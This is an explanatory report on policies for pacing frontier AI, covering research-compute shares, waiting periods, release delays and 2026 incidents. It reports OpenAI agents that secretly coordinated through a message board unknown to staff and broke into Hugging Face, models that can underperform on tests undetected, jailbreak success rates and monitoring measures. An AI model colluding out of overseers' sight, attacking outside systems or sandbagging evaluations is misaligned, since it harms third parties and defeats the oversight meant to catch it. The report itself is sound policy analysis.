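The AI Futures Project accepts a related criticism of its own proposal. A constant share adds most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels. The group would prefer that time later, when the risks are greater and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. Its projections come from a model, and the 2025 edition, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), described many of the parameters as intuitive guesses. The 2.2 in the example has no better basis, and any value from about 1.3 to 5 is defensible.

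### Leaks

A company that expects a halt could use its chips beforehand to generate a large stock of training data and save it for later. During the halt, its human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project considers these the two biggest weaknesses of the 100% rule.

A laboratory could also get around the limits through its customers. It could arrange for a friendly outside firm to buy access to its model, use the model to produce training examples, grade them and send them back. All of this would formally count as external inference. The laboratory could also train on records of what ordinary customers do. The proposal would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customer data. Both bans would have a drawback for companies, because real use helps show where a model fails.

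Researchers can also get more out of each chip. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research group Forethought interviewed AI researchers, who thought that plentiful AI labour could probably get significantly more insight from limited compute. Agents could remove subtle bugs before a run begins, stop failing experiments early and favour ideas that don't need large experiments. A compute limit would push companies towards this kind of work.

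The most serious weakness of the limit is the *overhang*, meaning capability or computing power that builds up under a limit and can take effect suddenly when it ends. Under the 70/25 rule, the chips moved out of research serve customers. On the day the rule lapsed, a company could move them back and multiply its research compute by five, while also using its stored data and more efficient methods.

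Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out how bad this could get under a much longer limit. "Plan A" is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the US and China that would pause software progress from about 2030 while both countries kept building data centres. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI improving AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5², or 25, times faster than without the deal, so what might have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴, or about 600, times faster and would take less than a day.

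How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the limit. As Forethought points out, someone who already considers extinction 99% likely loses little if the explosion speeds up. But if the risk of extinction was 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, the limit could create the danger it was meant to prevent. Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. It concedes that this has drawbacks, because large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small, efficient ones that do not, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

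The AI Futures Project thinks overhang is less of a problem for a purely domestic limit, which it expects to last about a year at most. That seems right for compute, since a year's growth in chips is small compared with the ten-thousandfold increase in Forethought's example. A fivefold jump in research compute in one day would still be a strange way to end a safety measure, but a government could avoid it by loosening the shares in steps.

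### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI began restricting its own training after its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's agents had cooperated for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that staff did not know about.

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models from running in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks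 and learns from the scores it receives.

OpenAI was also developing a model called Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

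By 18 August the two-week pause was over and smaller training runs and tests were under way, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cybersecurity research jobs also remained paused. Other research and product work continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the company planned to release the model soon but was still delaying some smaller experimental runs.

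OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other, strengthen its alignment training and extend its monitoring. When the new monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to stop the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, so some of the slowdown is permanent.

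Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. The pause shows that a large developer can stop selected training runs at short notice and restart them after making specific improvements. It provides much less evidence about a general limit on capability, because OpenAI chose what to stop, set the conditions for restarting and judged when it had met them, and the longest delay it described lasted weeks.

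A company that does this alone also has to worry about its competitors. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Anthropic's reason, that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead called for tools to coordinate pacing between companies and countries.

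### The case for restraint

Carlsmith argues that making AI systems safe takes time, and that if developers build each generation before they know how to make it safe, they may eventually build one that kills or disempowers everyone. AI can do much of the safety research, but how much time it has still matters. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. Anyone who admits that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but still rules out slowing down, is in effect planning to die in that case.

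Carlsmith also disputes the common view that competitors are bound to race, as they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival wins, any survivors also live under its rule. Racing is therefore the better choice if the rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning is probably not worth that. Each side wants to do what the other does. This is a stag hunt, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because an agreement to go slowly can hold without either side wanting to break it.

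The numbers are invented, and the argument fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, as Carlsmith acknowledges. But the argument does show that assuming the other side will race can be self-fulfilling.

### What a limit would cost

Delaying AI would also harm people if safe superintelligence would cure diseases and extend lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, judged only by the interests of people alive today, a slowdown of more than a few years would generally do more harm than good, even if the initial risk from AI is very high. On this view, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls during it.

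Carlsmith accepts the framework and uses his own figures. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. A year of work that cut the risk from 20% to 17% would easily meet that threshold. After a decade, the easy improvements would be gone, and another year might not reduce the risk enough. The argument therefore supports a delay of several years, perhaps more, but not waiting for a formal proof of safety. The 70/25 proposal would further reduce what people lose from a delay, because customers could keep using existing models and would probably have more compute available.

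Some people fear that a short pause would become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that society might well impose an indefinite ban in practice, and points to existing bans on other technologies that may never end. Carlsmith is more worried that a long ban would fail, because algorithms would keep improving outside it. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Carlsmith expects slower progress than that during a pause, because fewer people would be working on capability, with less compute for experiments. Waiting also carries a risk. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how events and changes in AI development could leave governments unable to restrain it later, even if they wanted to.

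A government with the power to stop training could also abuse it. Carlsmith considers this a modest problem within one country. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve training runs without owning the models. The AI Futures Project adds that a compute share applies equally to every leading company, so a government cannot easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. A company might still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but whether it spent its chips on customers is a factual question, so corruption would be easier to catch than if officials were making a judgement. Carlsmith worries more about worldwide limits. Making sure that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms would take surveillance that he finds frightening, and a single dominant power might end up controlling enforcement.

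### Would a US limit hand China the lead?

The most politically powerful objection is that China would keep going. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the US lead at about four to eight months. It estimated that if the US stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, longer than the lead because Chinese companies depend on American progress. They train models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called *distillation*, and they use algorithms that American laboratories discovered. *America First* makes the same point about foreign makers of open models, but it also says that nobody knows how much of their progress comes from copying.

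A complete halt would therefore lose the whole lead in about a year, while a slowdown would lose it more gradually. If China took 12 months to cover a six-month lead, it would be advancing at half the recent American pace. An American industry slowed 2.2 times would advance at 45% of its recent pace, so China would gain on it very slowly. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the slowed American companies would still release new models for Chinese companies to copy.

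Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that AI safety measures cost too little to decide the race. That may be true of testing and reporting rules, but it is hard to believe of a rule that cuts the compute for capability research by four fifths. Supporters of such a rule need a better answer to the concern that it would make America lose the race.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why slowing down need not cost the US its lead over China. The first is that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race to build superhuman AI, China may steal it, so a slower approach combined with an urgent effort on security could leave the US further ahead. The second is that the US could speed up again if China came too close, because the companies would still have their chips and could return them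 to research. The compute overhang would then serve as insurance. This would work only if the government could see how close China was, and it would mean a sudden acceleration when both countries had the most reason to cut corners.

Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit that limits on compute involve a trade-off. A limit that makes democracies lose their lead could help an authoritarian government gain lasting dominance, and he does not think the risk of extinction makes that danger negligible. The AI Futures Project's own figures suggest that domestic limits can provide only about one extra year. That year is most useful if companies use it for security and safety research and if the government times the limits to begin when AI is close to automating research. Gaining several years would require an agreement that includes China.

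## Limits on using the newest models for AI research

A waiting period keeps the newest model out of AI research for a time without limiting compute, whereas a cap on research compute still lets researchers use the strongest model they have. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would try 14-day waiting periods in its own AI research.

### Amodei's two essays

The announcement came in the second of two essays by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The other is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a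 botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying alignment on that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment.

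His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In the sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI:

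1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers with a government licence, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.
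5. Above certain capability thresholds, the government blocks training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas. He also thinks a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points, but complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

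The waiting period is the fourth principle. Amodei sees recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematics on their chips and to write code that filters data, and he sees no harm in that. At the other extreme is what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and says no company should do it. A wait would be a way to draw a line between the two. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency extend this substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

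Anthropic's own limit is much shorter, at 14 days. During that period after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it at once, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), and Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

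A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), attributes the choice of 14 days, when 60 to 90 would be better, to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects such pressure as an excuse in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei does not think Anthropic is on such a course, and he says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

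### The arithmetic of waiting

If each generation of models must help to build the next, and training takes no time, the wait alone limits the number of generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 (365 / 14). The AI Futures Project suggests nine months, which would allow at most about 1.3 (12 / 9).

A wait also means that researchers work with weaker models than the best in existence. How much weaker depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model is behind the frontier by a factor of

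2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4

If capability doubles every two months, the factor is 2^(9/2), or about 23.

| Wait | Most generations a year | Gap if capability doubles every 7 months | Gap if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 60 days | 6 | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 2.4 times | 23 times |

The seven-month figure is an older estimate from METR, which found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On this measure, a gap of 2.4 means that the newer model can complete tasks 2.4 times as long as the older model can, not that it is 2.4 times as useful to a researcher. The two-month figure is hypothetical and illustrates much faster progress.

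A fixed wait therefore has more effect the faster AI progresses, which the AI Futures Project regards as one of the wait's main attractions. The wait is a small burden if AI improves slowly, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose it. If they are wrong, the wait becomes a serious obstacle when the danger is greatest.

A 60-day wait also changes what the earlier growth model predicts. In that model's runaway case, each doubling took less time than the last, and all of them together took less than 21 months. With the wait, researchers can use only models that already exist for the next 60 days, so the models' help can't grow without limit during that time. Progress could still be extremely fast, and researchers could find ways to run more copies of the older models on the same chips.

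Short waits have less effect once training time is counted. If a company needs 60 days to build each generation, it can build about six a year with no wait, five with a 14-day wait and three with a 60-day wait. If it needed only ten days, a 14-day wait would cut the number from about 36 to 15. Anthropic's experiment would matter a lot if new generations arrived every couple of weeks, but much less at today's speeds.

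### How much time would 14 days buy?

Häggström calculates that if six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He calls this optimistic, partly because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

Research would continue with the previous model during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) accounts for this by adding the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest model of progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). In this forecast, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Over the whole path to superintelligence, a company loses only the equivalent of two or three full waits, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

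Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect on earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). By his median estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The ranges around these medians are very wide, and he made the generous assumption that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. His results fit Gould and Bostock's, but both come from the same group's model, so the agreement doesn't show that the model is right.

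These estimates are well below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. The waiting period he wants in law would provide about four months. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider limiting research compute instead. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

Postponing the pretraining run seems to have an even smaller effect. Lifland's model estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working in the meantime, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they have found since November. Amodei may still be right that six weeks is a large sacrifice, because a company can give up a lot commercially without delaying the technology much.

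Any restriction on research models would also have a limited effect at present. By METR's central estimates, banning AI from Anthropic's research altogether would cut the company's pace from 2 times its earlier rate to 1.2 times, a slowdown by a factor of about 1.7. Limiting researchers to slightly older models would slow the company less.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR overestimates AI's contribution to that acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. By his estimate, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for the extra compute. If so, a total ban would slow Anthropic by a factor of at most 1.3. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should restrict research compute instead. That is reasonable for 2026, but the argument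 gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research.

A 14-day wait would do very little to slow AI development, but it may be more useful as time to check a new model for bad behaviour. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic allowed only 24 hours for checks before wider internal use, and the worst behaviour appeared afterwards. Two weeks would give safety staff much longer to notice such behaviour before agents running on the new model started work on its successor. The wait would work better if staff gave the model realistic tasks, since some of the incidents happened during ordinary work. The experiment would also give Anthropic practice at enforcing a wait, which Lifland considers useful in itself.

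### Nine months, or a fixed ceiling

Under the AI Futures Project's rule, researchers may only use models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group wants the rule both to slow development and to delay the use of any model capable enough that it might sabotage safety research or secretly train its successor to share its own goals. The rule also adds more of its extra time at high levels of capability, where the group wants it, than a compute share would.

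One variant limits models by capability instead of age, so researchers could use any model that scores below a set level on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A government could also forbid AI assistance in AI research altogether, though the group thinks a limit on age or capability would be easier to sustain.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls the age limit a "lag" and the ceiling a "freeze". A lag slows the feedback loop because researchers get better models later, while a freeze nearly stops it because they get no better models. Under a freeze, researchers fall further behind for as long as the frontier advances. If capability doubles every seven months, their models are about 3 times weaker than the frontier a year after the ceiling starts to bind, and 11 times weaker after two years.

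A freeze would need someone to decide when to raise the ceiling, and companies would constantly press them to raise it. It would also need a test that directly measures skill at AI research, because a company could build a specialised model that scored modestly on a general index but was excellent at that work. Even with such a test, a ceiling would not stop a company from running far more copies of a permitted model.

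A long lag also creates an overhang, though a 14-day wait creates hardly any. If a nine-month lag were lifted all at once, researchers would suddenly gain access to every model from the past nine months. At a two-month doubling time, the best would be 23 times as capable as the one they had been using. As with compute shares, easing the limit in stages would avoid most of the jump.

AI safety researchers disagree about whether to restrict models or compute. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic favours blocking internal deployment over moving compute away from research. elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good or slightly better, but they would support whichever proved more politically feasible. Ideally they would use both, because capping compute slows research immediately, while delaying internal deployment has more effect in the long run.

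### Releasing a model before using it for research

A company's staff normally get a new model before anyone else. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its first outside partners did. If a company had to wait a long time before using a new model for AI research, customers would probably get the model first, because the company could still sell it. The company would also have one more reason to start earning money from the model, since it couldn't yet use it for research.

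The AI Futures Project thinks these limits would help society respond. People outside the company would see what the newest model could do, and find some of its faults, while researchers inside were still using an older one. Governments would be reacting to models on public sale rather than to rumours about what a laboratory had built with an unreleased one.

Whether the public gets a new model before the company's researchers do depends on how long the researchers must wait. Nine months leaves time for careful testing and a gradual release. Fourteen days is too short, particularly at Anthropic, which has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. Unless it lifts that pause, its researchers could start using the next model long before the public can.

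The reversal could also be dangerous. A model that finds security flaws without human help might do more harm if sold to the public than if used only inside a laboratory. A waiting period would not force Anthropic to release such a model, but Anthropic would be more tempted to release it with every month it went unused.

### What counts as AI research?

Anthropic's 14-day promise covers research "aimed at" improving future models, so whether it applies depends on the purpose of the work. Work often has more than one purpose. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to repair a data-processing library that both the safety team and the team preparing the next training run need fixed.

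Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen faced the same difficulty in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), where they designed a system for reporting how companies use compute. They count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also improves safety. The definition covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and running models to support any of these. They concede that there are many edge cases, but they care less about the exact wording than about making sure that nothing outside the definition can advance capability much.

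A definition this wide would hinder safety research during a waiting period, because safety researchers need to study the newest model and can use its help. Parekh notes that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that it used its models to find many of them. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they became too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests confining safety research to the share of compute whose results companies must publish, which looks like the better solution.

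Developers could also avoid the wait through small updates. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, but developers improve their models continually. If the threshold were 20% and a company produced a version that was 10% better every month, no single update would trigger a wait, yet after a year the model would be about three times as capable. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed a wait. The second update would then cross the threshold.

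Although every model has a date, an age limit would still require someone to decide how much extra training makes a model new, since a company could carry on training a nine-month-old one. elifland and romeo's neat solution is to let researchers use a newer model only if it is no more capable than the ones the company had trained nine months earlier.

The waiting period also has to start at the right time. A 14-day wait that began at the end of pretraining could end before post-training had made the model very useful. If the wait began only with the final version, the restriction would have to cover earlier versions too.

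### Rivals and customers

A company could also follow the rule for its own models while using a competitor's newer one. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so under a nine-month rule researchers would often do better with a competitor's latest public model than with their own old one. Two companies that sold their models promptly could use each other's newest ones, and the rule would delay neither. The AI Futures Project's wording avoids this because it applies to any AI that assists with the research, whoever made it. Anthropic's experiment covers only Anthropic's models.

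The problem gets worse if only the maker has to wait and the public receives the model first. Everyone else could then use the best model in the world for AI research before the company that built it could. That could include Chinese laboratories, if they managed to get access. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish an internal-only lag from a "uniform" one, which also binds customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models. These terms are meant to protect each company's business and don't limit its own research. They also haven't stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models.

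A uniform lag would be harder to enforce than those terms, because the provider would have to recognise frontier AI research among an enormous number of requests, and much of that research looks ordinary. A student reproducing a published experiment or a hospital training software to read scans may ask the same programming questions as someone improving a frontier model. If the provider refused all such questions, it would block a great deal of harmless work. If it relied on customers to state their purpose, it would mostly catch frontier researchers who answered honestly.

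Providers also can't see all the ways their models are used. Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, so the log in Dean and Larsen's reporting system would record how much these customers used a model but not what they asked it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see even how much people use the model.

A regulator would probably do better to start with the researchers. Only a few companies have enough compute to train a frontier model, and a rule could require their staff to use only permitted models, whether the company runs the models on its own chips or buys access to them. The rule would miss a small outside firm that used the newest model to discover a better training method and then sold the method to a laboratory. Catching that would require controlling trade in ideas as well as access to models, which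 a waiting period does not do.

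## Limits on public release

A limit on public release lets a company keep using a new model while the public waits, whereas under a long waiting period customers can use the model before the company's own researchers may. In 2026, developers and the US government held several models back from the public for about two weeks to several months.

### How developers hold a model back

Most limits on release start with tests. Under its safety rules, OpenAI uses the results to decide how much protection a model needs. A model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity can go on sale only once OpenAI judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Such tests work only if the model shows what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the finished GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to underperform in tests, it could do so without being caught.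 OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, so this result is not a sign that Astra underperformed deliberately of its own accord. But a low score on a dangerous skill is now weaker evidence that a model lacks the skill.

The developer can then give the model to selected partners. Anthropic itself chose the first partners for Mythos Preview. OpenAI instead gave access to security specialists it had verified, and Neowin reported that OpenAI was opening its security-focused tools to thousands of developers. Anthropic has since added its own verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

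In a staged release, a developer gives more users access in steps. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cybersecurity functions remained limited to a small group of testers.

A developer can also release a model but refuse some uses of it. Anthropic, for example, offers one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only trusted partners can use it.

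OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse prohibited requests, even disguised ones. Separate classifiers check its output as it is generated, and if they detect possible misuse, they can pause generation while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI may then review the rest of the account, since an attacker can split a prohibited task into harmless-looking pieces.

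None of these layers is reliable alone. On OpenAI's collection of cyber *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so about one in twelve still got past Astra's training. Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security.

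### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and on 7 April the company announced that only partners would get it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported at the time that the partners formed Project Glasswing, a consortium meant to harden existing software against such models. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It released Fable 5, rather than Mythos Preview, to the general public.

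On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a classified benchmark to identify the most capable models, and for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to them. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

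The government's access lasts up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). News reports described the 30 days as coming before public release, but the law firm Alston & Bird gives the wording as 30 days before release to "other trusted partners". Under that wording, if the government used its full 30 days and the developer then gave partners a month of access before public release, the public would wait about two months.

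On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government took the much blunter step of applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Commerce Department letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood the cause to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases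 through a transparent process set out in law.

The newsletter Transformer called the order arbitrary in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress no other agencies had reviewed it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

By then the government had also intervened in OpenAI's next release. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI released it to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees officials were approving access "customer by customer". The framework that the executive order promised did not exist yet.

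The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, ran further tests. The government agreed to a wide release on 8 July, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported, and the model went on general sale on 9 July, after 13 days of limited release. OpenAI had accepted the limited release as a short-term step but opposed making it the default, partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems.

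The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. Customers who cannot see the criteria cannot tell whether a model was delayed for safety or for some other reason. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company that has seen a competitor lose its best models for 19 days will not treat a government request as voluntary. It also warns that a president could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also concluded in June that the scheme amounted to pre-approval.

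Companies also still delay releases on their own initiative. OpenAI pulled a release at the end of September over security worries, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected GPT-6.1 to be late.

### What a delay buys

The clearest benefit of limiting public release is time to repair software. Someone has to find a flaw, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, and users have to install it. Giving partners early access to a strong model speeds up finding and fixing flaws, but installation depends on how quickly millions of people and firms update their machines. Partners therefore need a head start even if they find every flaw on the first day.

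A stronger model may well find flaws that an earlier one missed, in which case its release will also need a delay to provide another head start. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had known about, which OpenAI then began reporting to the maintainers.

Institutions also need time to respond to a new model, and a delay only helps them if they know what is coming. Anthropic published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview even though nobody outside the partner group could use the model. The announcement set off the process that led to the executive order eight weeks later. Eight weeks is fast for a government, but much longer than the 13 days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited release.

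Small trials can reveal faults before they affect everyone. OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview to find out whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest customers could still get their work done. A trial of this size is good at catching common problems and poor at catching rare ones. If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each task, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is

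1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model does something destructive once in a million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. If customers later run ten million tasks a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day. Even after a careful trial, developers therefore need to monitor a model after release and be able to withdraw it.

### How long a delay can last

Attackers don't need a closed model once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. They can run the open model on their own computers, without a classifier monitoring their use, and train away its refusals. Delaying a closed model's release therefore keeps a dangerous ability from attackers until the model is released or an open model catches up, whichever comes first.

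The best open models are currently months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

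The cybersecurity estimate is more useful here because the risk of cyberattacks was the main reason for the delays of 2026. It implies that in mid-October the best open models were roughly as skilled at cybersecurity as the leading closed models had been between mid-March and mid-April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Epoch AI's comparison includes restricted models like that one, Glasswing's partners had about six months before anyone could download something similar. If it includes only models on general sale, they had longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models. Withholding a model can also lengthen the lag, because competitors cannot query it to distil its abilities into their own models.

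A 30-day review fits easily into six months, and so would a delay of three or four months. After a year, the delay would mostly inconvenience honest customers. Refusals also lose much of their value over time. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, keep an ability from attackers only until an open model offers the same ability without safeguards.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

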